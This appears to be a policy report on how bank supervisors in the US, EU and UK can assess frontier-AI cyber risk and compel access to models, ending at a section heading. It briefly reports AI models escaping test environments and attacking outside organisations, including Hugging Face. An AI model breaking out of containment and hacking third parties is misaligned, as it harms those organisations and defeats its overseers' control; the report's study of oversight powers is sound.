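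An examiner can get around part of the problem by asking how the bank would handle several different numbers of flaws per week. A bank that can show how it would handle 200 is ready for 145. But preparing for the worst case costs money, and a bank with a limited budget could reasonably object that it is spending more because its supervisor is uncertain.

### The Bank of England's scenarios

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, dealt with the same uncertainty when it discussed frontier AI in June. It used three indicative scenarios instead of a single forecast. According to Bailey, the balance between attackers and defenders depends on how quickly firms improve at finding and fixing flaws, whether the next advances in AI are more useful for attack or for defence, and how soon criminals get hold of frontier models.

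By examining banks, supervisors can answer only the first of these questions. They can see whether British banks are patching faster than they did in April. To answer the second, the Bank would need to test new models itself or see someone else's test results. The answer to the third depends on developers' safeguards, on theft and on the progress of open-weight models.

Cyber risk varies between the scenarios, but in all of them firms may have many more flaws to assess and repair. Bailey concluded that firms should plan for a lasting increase in patching. This advice is sound even without knowledge of the model, because it does not depend on which scenario is right, but banks must still guess whether the amount of patching will double or quintuple.

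The web page for the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) lists "differing access to AI capabilities" among the causes of increased cyber risk. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, noted in its summary that the Bank would also consult on rules for managing cyber risk. If those rules include numerical limits, such as a maximum time for applying critical patches, the Bank will need evidence about attackers to justify them.

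### US guidance on banks' own models

American supervisors put less in writing. Pape (2026) wrote in *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* on 29 May that US regulators had set no formal expectations about AI's effect on cyber risk. But in April they had issued a document that some readers might read as a decision to ignore models like Mythos.

On 17 April three US bank supervisors replaced their 2011 guidance for banks on model risk: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the OCC (short for Office of the Comptroller of the Currency). *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Guynn, 2026; SR 26-2) defines a model as a quantitative method that turns data into estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default. A footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text or code, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself,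 because both are "novel and rapidly evolving".

The guidance concerns models that banks use, so it would not cover how to assess an attacker's model even without the exclusion. The exclusion matters more for a bank that uses Mythos to scan its own code. For a conventional model bought from a vendor, the guidance recommends checking that it performs as expected, for instance by comparing its output with real outcomes. If Mythos scans a payment system and finds nothing, the bank could run a similar check by planting known flaws in a copy of the software and counting how many the model finds, but SR 26-2 contains no such recommendation.

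Under the same footnote, banks are still expected to apply their general risk management to the excluded tools, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reads it as keeping generative AI under the expectations that apply to banks generally. The guidance is weak even for the models it covers, since examiners will not criticize a bank solely for disregarding it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* makes the fair complaint that banks had to sort out the problems of agentic AI for themselves. The agencies plan to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, so they may say more later.

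Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, defended the exclusion ten days later. She argued in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (2026) that supervisors had stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose and that a fast-changing technology might need a different approach.

Bowman also chairs a committee of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of financial authorities. The committee drafted sound practices for the use of AI in finance, which went out for consultation in June. Bailey's letter describes twelve practices, one of which covers cyber risk and includes early lessons from frontier models. Like SR 26-2, the draft mainly addresses how financial firms should adopt AI, so it will probably help examiners more with a bank's use of Mythos than with criminals' use of it.

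### The new test for "unsafe or unsound" practices

A second American change more directly affects what an examiner can do about slow patching. US law lets regulators order a bank to stop an "unsafe or unsound practice", and in serious cases fine it, but does not define the term. Some courts have used a description that John Horne, a federal regulator, gave Congress in 1966. He described it as conduct that is contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation and whose "possible consequences" would be abnormal risk, loss or damage.

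The OCC (2026) and the FDIC have now narrowed this. They proposed a rule in October 2025, issued the final version on 27 August 2026, and set 2 November as its effective date. Under the rule, a bank's practice is unsafe or unsound only if it departs from generally accepted standards of prudent operation and meets one of these conditions:

- If continued, it is likely to do material harm to the bank's financial condition.
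- If continued, it is likely to present a material risk of loss to the federal fund that insures deposits.
- It has already done material harm to the bank's financial condition.

"Financial condition" includes capital, earnings and the cash available to meet withdrawals. Damage to a bank's reputation counts only if it affects these.

The rule also limits matters requiring attention, the formal findings that examiners use far more routinely than enforcement orders. These findings have a lower test, which is met if material harm "could reasonably be expected" under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions. The agencies explained that these conditions need not be the most likely ones. They said that in 2022 examiners could have cited a bank for being vulnerable to a sharp rise in interest rates, the weakness that helped bring down Silicon Valley Bank the following year. A breach of banking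 law can also justify a finding. For anything less, examiners may make a suggestion but not a formal finding.

A cybersecurity weakness can meet the test, depending on how severe and how likely the harm would be. The agencies gave unsupported operating systems and poor patch management as examples of weaknesses that other controls may not make up for, and noted that attackers commonly exploit them.

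Two other parts of the rule make the examiner's knowledge of attackers more important. Examiners must base findings on "objective facts and sound reasoning", although they do not have to put a number on the risk. And a bank does not have to follow best practice, even if its peers do better. If most banks install critical patches within 30 days, 30 days looks like a generally accepted standard. The agencies reserve the right to decide that a widespread practice is imprudent, but they would need facts to support that decision, such as a test showing that a model can turn a patch into a working attack overnight.

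### A rare but very costly loss

The word "likely" causes the most trouble when an event is improbable and ruinous. A hypothetical bank has $10 billion in capital and earns $1 billion a year. This year, one of its loan portfolios has a 60% chance of losing $300 million, and its slow software patching creates a 3% chance of an attack that would cost $6 billion. The expected loss from each is $180 million.

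An examiner could easily call the loss on the loans likely, and $300 million is nearly a third of the bank's profit. The attack is much harder to fit into the rule, although it would destroy more than half of the bank's capital. If the bank did nothing, the chance of at least one such attack over five years would be about 14%.

Several commenters on the proposal objected that the standard would stop examiners from dealing with low-probability, high-impact risks. The agencies kept the word but refused to equate it with a chance above 50%, and they set no period within which the harm must occur. The appropriate period depends partly on how large the harm would be, so an examiner could argue for considering the $6 billion loss over a long period. But the chance must be more than "speculative or merely possible", and a bank's lawyers might not accept that 14% over five years meets that test.

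The examiner has two other options. The first is to use the condition about the insurance fund, which the agencies intended to catch practices that materially raise the probability of failure. A $6 billion loss could make the bank fail, and this condition seems to fit a rare disaster better than the one about financial harm. The second is to issue a matter requiring attention, for which a serious attack need only be a reasonable expectation under foreseeable conditions. After the AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported in November, it would be hard to argue that such conditions are unforeseeable.

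Knowledge of the model could change the answer. If good tests showed that a new model raised the yearly chance of the attack from 3% to 15%, the chance over five years would be about 56%, and the loss would be likely in the ordinary sense of the word, even though the bank's patching had not worsened. An examiner without those tests would either keep using 3% or have to defend a higher number with evidence from simulated networks that do not resemble the bank's.

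### The Fed's principles and its examiners

The Fed did not join the rule. It adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (*OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"*, 2026). In October 2025, the Fed's supervision managers issued a statement of operating principles to staff. *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) replaced it in April, and the Fed published another version on 24 September.

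According to Orrick's *Fed issues updated statement outlining supervisory principles* (2026), the April version gives supervision two main objectives. Supervisors should identify significant threats to banks and to financial stability as early as possible, along with violations of law, and should get banks to take proportionate action. The original statement, the Federal Reserve's *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, also told examiners to use their judgment and to refer a material financial risk to their superiors if existing tools did not deal with it adequately. On paper, an examiner worried about Mythos therefore had grounds to raise the concern with superiors.

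There may be fewer examiners to do this work. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2025 that the Fed planned to cut its supervision staff by 30%. That figure does not show how many of the departing staff worked on cybersecurity. Losing a specialist who can read a bank's network diagrams would hurt this work more than losing several loan reviewers. Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, by contrast, assigned more staff and money to cyber risk, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*.

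*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported in October that three top US regulators, including the Fed, were questioning banks about advanced models. They asked whether banks used Chinese-developed technology, used AI agents in cyber defence, and could control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the ECB were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans.

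The American questions are mainly about the AI a bank has chosen to use. Except from the question on cyber defence, a supervisor would learn little about how the bank would cope with an attacker's model. The list comes from unnamed sources and is surely incomplete, since examinations are confidential and examiners were already checking banks' patching before Mythos.

Concern about AI persists inside the Fed. Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reported in November that 87% of the contacts surveyed for the Fed's latest financial stability report called AI a salient risk. They mentioned cyberattacks, the financing of the AI industry and a possible fall in share prices.

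### Warren's criticism and Bowman's defence

In a June letter to Bessent published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the administration was weakening bank supervision just as Mythos made cyberattacks more dangerous. She cited the Fed's staff cuts and the loss of almost a third of the workforce at CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, which scans banks' internet-facing systems for flaws. She wrote that Bessent had "merely convened a meeting" with bank chiefs and asked Anthropic for the model.

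Warren's main legal objection was to the word "likely" in what was then still a proposal. Specialists assess cyber risk by weighing the probability of an attack together with its consequences. A discovered flaw that nobody has exploited is hard to describe as likely to cause harm, and its financial cost is hard to estimate. Warren also thought the proposal gave too little weight to policies and internal controls, which determine how a bank manages these risks.

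Warren overstated the limit on examiners when she wrote in the letter that they could act only if harm was likely. The proposal already had the lower test for matters requiring attention, and the final rule kept both tests. Her claim is more accurate for enforcement orders, which a regulator needs when a bank ignores a finding. Under the final rule, failing to correct a finding is not in itself an unsafe or unsound practice, so the regulator would still have to show that the underlying weakness was likely to do material harm.

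Bowman had set out the opposing view in late April, saying that the Fed was shifting its attention to material financial risk and prioritizing the problems that cause banks to fail. She wanted guidance that could adapt as AI developed, and she worried that vague or outdated requirements would discourage banks, especially smaller ones with fewer resources, from adopting useful tools. She considered Mythos a threat but also a useful tool, because a bank could use it to find its own flaws.

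There are good reasons for this. Examiners have limited time, and a bank can spend a month rewriting its patching policy to satisfy them without installing any patches. The OCC and FDIC cite a commenter who claimed that a high percentage of findings concern non-financial risks. A fixed rule could also go out of date quickly. If regulators had set a 14-day patching deadline in January, banks might still have treated it as sufficient in December.

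The approach fits some risks better than others. Bad loans or too much exposure to interest rates usually show up in a bank's accounts before it fails, but a bank with 1,400 unrepaired flaws may report record profits until the day of the attack. Peter Routledge, the head of Canada's OSFI, made a similar argument in October 2025, saying supervisors had learned from hard experience that capital and liquidity are lagging indicators. The OCC and FDIC rejected the claim that weak policies give early warning of financial trouble, saying it did not match their experience as supervisors. That experience comes mostly from credit and funding problems, because no large US bank has yet failed from a cyberattack.

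Bowman and Warren disagree more about how much discretion examiners should have than about cyber risk. The final rule would let an examiner cite a bank for poor patching, as Warren wants, but only if the examiner can connect it to a material financial loss, as Bowman's approach requires. The rule has been in effect for only a month, so it is not yet known how often examiners will be able to make that connection.

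### Lack of access and weaker supervision

The new rules and the lack of access to the model cause different problems, though critics of the administration tend to discuss them together. ECB supervisors had no known access to Mythos in July, yet they required every large bank to produce a plan with dates and a budget. So lack of access does not explain why US regulators had set no formal expectations by the end of May. They may have preferred private conversations with banks, or been reluctant to add requirements while they were removing others.

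The OCC and FDIC rule took effect in November and applies only to supervision after that, so it could not have legally prevented a finding in spring or summer. Some examiners may have anticipated it, though. The Fed's principles were in place before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so they could have influenced the Fed's examinations from the start.

The table sorts the problems by what would solve each one. "Earlier standards" means the broader approach to findings and enforcement that US regulators used before October 2025.

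| Problem | Would evaluation access for the supervisor help? | Would the earlier standards help? |
|---|---|---|
| The examiner does not know how quickly a model can exploit a new patch | Yes, if the tests used software that banks run | No |
| The bank cannot search its own code with the strongest model | No; the bank needs defensive access | No |
| A rare but ruinous attack does not count as "likely" harm | Only if tests showed that it was less rare | Yes |
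| The bank's patching policy is poor, but the examiner cannot link it to a material loss | Sometimes | Yes |
| There are too few examiners to check whether patches were installed | No | No; the agency needs more staff |

The problems can also make each other worse. Under a standard that accepts possible harm, an examiner with general evidence about AI could demand faster patching. The new standards require a more specific case, and an examiner without access to the model has less evidence to support one. Public tests can provide some of that evidence. AISI's December results, for example, would help an American examiner argue that a serious attack is foreseeable.

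European and American supervisors differ most clearly in how they treat old findings. The ECB told banks to fix their open cybersecurity findings first. The FDIC is reviewing its outstanding findings and will either convert them to the new standard or close them, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. Closing a finding about missing paperwork does no harm, but if the FDIC closes one about slow patching because an examiner cannot show that a loss is reasonably foreseeable, the bank will have less reason to fix the problem. A test of the model would have strengthened the examiner's case.

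## Legal powers that could compel access

A bank supervisor can order a bank to hand over almost any record, but Anthropic and OpenAI are not banks. Some laws also give public authorities powers over technology suppliers or AI developers. Of the main laws of this kind in the United States, the EU and Britain, only the EU's AI Act expressly lets an authority test a model without the developer's agreement. It gives that power to the European Commission, which does not supervise banks.

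### The Bank Service Company Act

The main US law on banks' suppliers is the Bank Service Company Act of 1962. It covers companies that banks jointly own to share back-office work, as well as outside contractors. According to GovInfo's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, when a contractor performs a covered service, the bank's federal regulator can examine that performance to the same extent as if the bank had done the work on its own premises. The bank must tell the regulator about the arrangement within 30 days of signing the contract or of the work starting, whichever comes first.

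The Act gives this power to the agency that regularly examines the bank. The OCC examines nationally chartered banks, such as JPMorganChase's main subsidiary, while the Fed supervises the parent company. The Fed was asking for access to Mythos in July, but the OCC had the better claim to use the Act for most of the largest banks.

The services covered by the Act, according to GovInfo's text, include sorting checks, calculating interest, mailing statements and other "clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical, or similar functions". Regulators have long examined data-processing companies on this basis. The list less clearly covers searching a bank's code for security flaws. An agency could argue that this is a modern form of data processing, and a developer could reply that it resembles nothing on the list.

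Even if the agency won that argument, it could examine only the service Anthropic provides to the bank. Suppose JPMorganChase uses Mythos to search its payment software for flaws. An examiner could ask Anthropic how it stores the bank's code, which employees can see the flaws Mythos finds, and how often it misses one. The examiner could not use the same power to switch off the model's safeguards and have it attack a simulated bank network, because Anthropic performs no such service for JPMorganChase. That test would show what a criminal could do with the model, which has little to do with the quality of Anthropic's service to the bank.

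If no bank uses a model, there is no service to examine, so the Act does not cover an unreleased model or one that a developer supplies only to software companies.

It is also weaker against contractors than against companies that banks own. The Act subjects bank-owned companies to the same enforcement law as banks, but its provision on contractors has no equivalent wording. An agency might rely on its general power to issue orders under the Act, or tell the bank to end the contract. The Act's ban on unreasonable discrimination between banks also applies only to bank-owned companies, so a bank that Anthropic turned down in April could not have used it to demand a place in Project Glasswing.

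There is no public sign that a US agency has used the Act to examine an AI developer.

### The Digital Operational Resilience Act

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to about twenty kinds of financial firm since January 2025, and most of its duties fall on those firms. For example, it requires some banks to undergo realistic intrusion tests. But as ActuIA pointed out in May, DORA does not oblige anyone to give the banks a tool like Mythos for these tests.

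DORA reaches suppliers partly through their contracts with banks. If a supplier supports a critical or important function of a bank, the contract must give the bank and its supervisor rights to inspect and audit the supplier.

The three European Supervisory Authorities can also designate a supplier as critical, and one of them then oversees it directly. The overseer can demand documents, investigate, inspect premises and make recommendations. If the supplier refuses to provide information or admit inspectors, the overseer can impose a penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of refusal, for up to six months. The overseer can inspect premises outside the EU only with the supplier's consent, and the authorities of that country can object.

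The first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, had 19 companies. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not Anthropic or OpenAI.

This is partly because, when deciding whether to designate a supplier, the authorities consider how heavily important financial firms rely on it and how hard it would be to replace. A model that could help criminals attack every bank in Europe would not meet this test if no bank relied on it. If banks came to rely on Anthropic, the overseer could ask about the security and continuity of the service, and perhaps for relevant test results. But DORA does not expressly give the overseer a right to run the model to measure how well it attacks.

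### Britain's critical third parties

Britain has a similar regime, in which the Treasury designates critical third parties and the Bank of England and the FCA oversee them. Under section 312L of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, designation depends on whether a failure of the company's services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it (HM Treasury, 2024).

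The first designations took effect on 13 July 2026. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) lists four companies, all European subsidiaries of the US technology groups Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026) describes them as part of a rolling programme. But the Treasury told Parliament's Treasury Committee that it expected to designate "only a small number" of providers, according to HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* (2026). There is no public sign of another designation since July.

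Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is on the list. The Treasury designated Google, Microsoft and Amazon because so many banks run their systems on these companies' clouds, although all three also develop AI models and sell other developers' models through their cloud businesses.

Once the Treasury has designated a company, the regulators can make rules for it, demand information, commission an expert review and direct it to act. They could ask Google Cloud how it would contain an intruder using a frontier model, and the answer would be useful because so many banks share its systems. They would find it much harder to justify demanding to test an unreleased Gemini model, because the regime is designed to keep services running.

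Bailey acknowledged a gap in July when he told Hillier that the authorities must also be mindful of important suppliers below the threshold for designation. The Bank of England relies mainly on each bank to check its own suppliers of this kind. A developer that gives a restricted model to a handful of banks would probably be one of them.

### What the AI Act lets the Commission demand

The AI Act gives more weight to the risk a model poses than to how many banks depend on it. The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for developers of general-purpose models. The risks it can address include cyber offence, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026 and apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered.

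The European Commission's *Article 91* contains the simpler power, to request documents and any other information needed to assess whether the developer is complying with the Act. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can go further and evaluate the model, after consulting a board of member-state representatives. It may do so in two situations:

- The information obtained under Article 91 is not enough to assess compliance.
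- The AI Office is investigating systemic risks at EU level, for example after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

The second would suit a supervisor's concerns better because the AI Office would not have to suspect the developer of breaking a rule. Concern about attacks on many banks at once could plausibly qualify.

The European Commission can ask for access through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send requests to a model, or by other technical means. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, lists what these means can include, namely access to the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the computers that host it, and every level of access the developer's own employees have. The developer must also remove constraints that would materially impede the evaluation.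 The Commission could argue that these include filters that block evaluators' requests about hacking.

The Commission may require the developer to switch off logging of the tests. This would matter to a bank supervisor, because a realistic test might contain details of a bank's defences that the developer should not see. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to run the tests. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with a developer over at least the previous 12 months, which could rule out some of the people who know these models best.

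A developer that obstructs an evaluation risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, said that blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own", according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission can also keep a model off the market in urgent cases, but only if it finds in an initial examination that the developer has broken the Act.

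The AI Office is fairly small for such strong powers. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported before August that about 40 of the office's staff worked on AI safety.

The powers also do not cover some models. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". A developer that supplies nobody in the EU can argue that it has not placed its model on the EU market. It is debatable whether Anthropic had placed Mythos Preview on that market in April, when euro-area banks had no access but some of Anthropic's multinational partners had European staff. The question had no practical effect then, because the Commission could not yet enforce the rules.

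### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission first used its information power on two incidents from the summer. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was already talking to both companies on 31 July, two days before it gained its powers.

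Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as cited in Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said on 14 October that the office's first requests concerned security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models, but she did not name the companies.

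Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. So the Commission has used Article 91, but there is no public evidence that it has used Article 92 to demand access to a model.

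The requests could lead to an evaluation, because unsatisfactory answers would meet the first condition in Article 92. The Commission can ask for access without first opening a formal investigation. Before imposing a fine, it must give the developer at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings.

The Commission may move too slowly for a supervisor who needs to know about this year's models. Four months after the powers took effect, it was still reading answers about incidents from July, and OpenAI had meanwhile released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. An evaluation alone could be faster than an investigation into whether a company broke the law, but the Commission has not yet shown how fast.

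### The argument over research

Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers the summer's incidents, because they happened during tests. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* contains two relevant exemptions. One exempts models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The other exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service.

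The second exemption is the better defence for a company like OpenAI, which develops models to sell. Recital 25 of the Act, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, confirms that the exemption covers "product-oriented" research. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses this phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory. A model that escapes from a test and hacks a stranger's server is acting in the real world, but not as part of a planned trial.

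The Commission could answer in at least two ways. If a model was already on sale in the EU when it escaped, the test did not come before its release, so the exemption would not apply. If the model went on sale later, the Commission could look at how the developer assessed the model's risks. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

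*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) provides some support for that approach. Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, notes that developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development before release. The Commission could therefore ask about early testing once the finished model was covered, even if that testing was exempt when it took place. A developer would object that this makes the exemption nearly worthless for any model that succeeds commercially.

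Pistillo also argues that the Act can apply to a model used only internally, for instance to write the company's own software, once the company starts using it for its work. On this reading, the Act does not cover testing before that stage or models that exist solely for scientific research. The question is open because the Act does not explicitly mention internal use. If Pistillo is right, a developer could not avoid the Act by keeping its best model for its own staff, although the case for covering internal use is easier to make when the staff are in the EU.

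A bank supervisor can tolerate an exemption for early research more easily than one for internal use. Few people can misuse a model during a few weeks of testing, but a company might use a powerful model internally for a year, during which time someone could steal it.

### Whether the results could reach the ECB

Suppose the Commission tested how quickly a model can turn a patch into a working attack. According to ActuIA, Elderson has put the time at about thirty minutes, down from several weeks. An ECB examiner reviewing a bank's patching deadlines would want to know whether the Commission's figure was closer to thirty minutes or three days.

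It is unclear from the AI Act whether the ECB may receive confidential information that the Commission obtains. Article 78, in the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential information it obtains in its work. A later paragraph of the article, in the copy published by DATUREX, preserves the rights and duties of the Commission, member states and "their relevant authorities" to exchange information and issue warnings. That paragraph does not name the ECB, which is an EU institution rather than an authority of a member state.

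Another part of the Act does require national authorities that check banks' use of AI to report to the ECB anything of potential interest to its supervisors. This duty could cover a bank's own lending software, but it does not apply to the Commission's evaluations of general-purpose models.

The Commission could probably share a conclusion, such as a range for the time an attack takes, without revealing the weights or the developer's methods. The exact prompts that produced the attack would be much harder to share, and most examiners would not need them. A written agreement between the Commission and the ECB would settle much of this in advance, including who may see unpublished results, but no such agreement is public.

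### What three US states require

California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier models that mostly require developers to document what they do and report when something goes wrong.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. As Pistillo notes, the framework must cover the developer's internal use of its models, so the law applies to some models that only the developer can use. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. The public does not see these reports, but the office must publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027.

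New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The office that administers the law is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks. A financial supervisor will therefore receive reports directly from AI developers, although the office and the department's bank examiners do different jobs.

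A similar Illinois law also starts in 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could find that a developer had published a good framework and ignored it, but a bank could not learn from that finding how fast to install patches.

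None of the three laws appears to give any agency, including a bank supervisor, the right to run a model itself. Examiners in any state can read the published frameworks to learn which tests a developer has promised to do.

### A developer that refuses

In a hypothetical case, a developer whose offices and computers are all abroad gives a restricted model to two large local banks, which use it to search their own code for flaws. The bank supervisor asks to test the model, and the developer refuses. The table shows what each authority could do if this happened in its territory.

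| Authority | Lawful next step | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| OCC or Federal Reserve | Demand the banks' contracts, scan results and usage records; the banks' regulator could also try to examine the service under the Bank Service Company Act | Code scanning may not be a covered service, and the Act gives no right to test the model for other purposes |
| ECB | Demand the same records; use audit rights in the banks' contracts if the model supports a critical or important function | Cannot order an evaluation of the model |
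| European Supervisory Authorities | Oversee the developer, if they first designate it as critical | Two banks' use of a scanning tool is probably not enough |
| European Commission | Request information, then demand access to the model and fine the developer if it refuses | Must have grounds under Article 92; may not be free to share everything with the ECB |
| Bank of England and FCA | Demand records from the banks and commission an expert review of their use of the model | No direct power over the developer unless the Treasury designates it |
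| California, New York and Illinois | Enforce publication, reporting and, in Illinois, audits, if the developer falls under the law | Cannot make the developer open the model to a bank supervisor |

The Commission has by far the strongest position. Supplying the model to two EU banks would probably count as placing it on the EU market, even if the developer charged nothing. A developer with no offices in the EU must appoint a representative there, so the Commission would have somebody to send its demand to.

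Any bank supervisor could ask the two banks to run the model against copies of their own networks and report how far it got, since a bank can usually authorise an attack on its own systems. The developer's terms might forbid this, and the model's safeguards might interfere with the test. But the supervisor would learn something about the two banks, which it is most entitled to ask about. It would need the developer's permission to read the results only if the contract restricted disclosure, and even then a bank can rarely use a private contract to withhold information from its examiners.

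A supervisor could also threaten to stop the banks from using the model until the developer cooperated. The threat might work on a developer that valued those customers. If the developer still refused, carrying out the threat would make the banks less safe, because they would lose a tool for finding their own flaws while criminals would lose nothing.

### When the developer's government forbids access

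All of this assumes that the developer is free to comply. If its home government had imposed an order like the US export controls of June, which barred foreign nationals from accessing two Anthropic models, the developer could break the law at home by obeying the Commission. Sending weights to Brussels would be an export, and letting a European official use the model through an API could be one too.

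The developer would then have to choose between a penalty at home and a fine in the EU. The Commission's implementing regulation contains no exception for a foreign ban, though it allows extra time if the developer gives good reasons. The Commission could also narrow its request to information that the ban did not cover, such as existing test reports.

The Commission could also appoint an American expert to run the tests in the United States. The implementing regulation sets conditions on experts' independence and security but not on their nationality. Appointing an American would avoid giving a foreign national access to the model, but the expert might still need a US licence to send detailed results to Brussels.

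The same order could also cut off the two banks. The developer might then argue that it no longer offered the model in the EU. The Commission could reply that the developer had already placed the model on the market, but the Commission would still have no practical way to run it on computers in California.

British and American supervisors would have the same problem with a foreign developer, and they have fewer legal powers. A fine can make refusal expensive, but the threat of one is weaker if the developer's home government supports the refusal. The Next Web reported that Donald Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law. The Commission would therefore also have to consider how the US government might respond to a demand for a model it had restricted.

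## Public testing institutes as evaluators for sector supervisors

A bank supervisor that cannot force a developer to give it access to a model can ask another public body for its test results. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government institutes that test frontier models with the developers' consent. If their results reached bank supervisors quickly and in enough detail, the Bank of England and the Federal Reserve might not need their own evaluation access, though they would still want defensive access for their payment systems.

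### How AISI gets and tests a model

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of Britain's science ministry, dates from November 2023. It describes its work as research into what advanced AI can do and how to reduce the risks. It does not supervise companies. It also has no legal power to make a developer share a model, and Parliament would have to legislate to give it one, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

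Testing therefore depends on the developer's consent. Anthropic gave AISI early access to Mythos Preview, as City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat* reported in April. Most terms of such arrangements are private. AISI has announced a memorandum of understanding with Google DeepMind on joint research, but such memorandums usually record intentions and are hard to enforce.

AISI typically tests models before their public release, so developers can fix weaknesses before customers or criminals find them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI's early tests have identified dozens of vulnerabilities. Developers presumably see at least the results they need to fix them.

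AISI chooses the tasks and has published reports on several models, including Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A public report on hacking must omit some details, since a full record of a successful attack would help future attackers. A bank supervisor might want some of those details, such as which defences slowed the model down.

### What reaches the Bank of England

British ministers heard about the Mythos Preview result quickly. Within days of Anthropic's announcement, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said, "We've taken action based on our findings," but did not say what the action was. Around the same time, officials from the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury were working with the NCSC to examine weaknesses in critical IT systems, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability*.

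The Bank's best-documented contacts on the subject are with the NCSC, a fellow member of the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group. After the group discussed Mythos in April, its co-chairs, the Bank and UK Finance, declared that the industry "is prepared for these developments" (James, *UK financial sector prepared for Mythos and others, says BoE co-chaired group*). Most large British banks had no access to the model at the time, so they could not have reached that conclusion by testing their systems with it. In May the FCA, Bank of England and Treasury told firms to follow publications from the resilience group and the NCSC.

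The Bank of England added another forum in July. The Bank's *Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum (FAISF)* (2026) describes meetings where the largest UK-headquartered banks and operators of market infrastructure, such as payment systems, compare their experience of using frontier AI for defence. The FCA, the Treasury and the NCSC also take part, but the Bank does not list AISI among the participants.

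The Bank also appears to be in direct contact with AISI. Its July *Financial Stability Report* draws on AISI's testing, according to UK Finance. In *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail*, Bailey wrote that the Bank was "working at speed" with AISI and the NCSC.

No public document confirms that AISI has given the Bank of England unpublished results. The Bank's July letter to Hillier mentions contact with AISI but cites a published evaluation, as a public letter would. AISI's staff have probably told the Bank some things that are not on the institute's website, but neither body has published an agreement that gives the Bank a right to see results. If AISI found that a model could turn a new patch into a working attack within an hour, it is unclear whether AISI would have to tell the Bank, whether the developer could object, or whether an examiner could quote the figure to a bank.

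### CAISI's agreements

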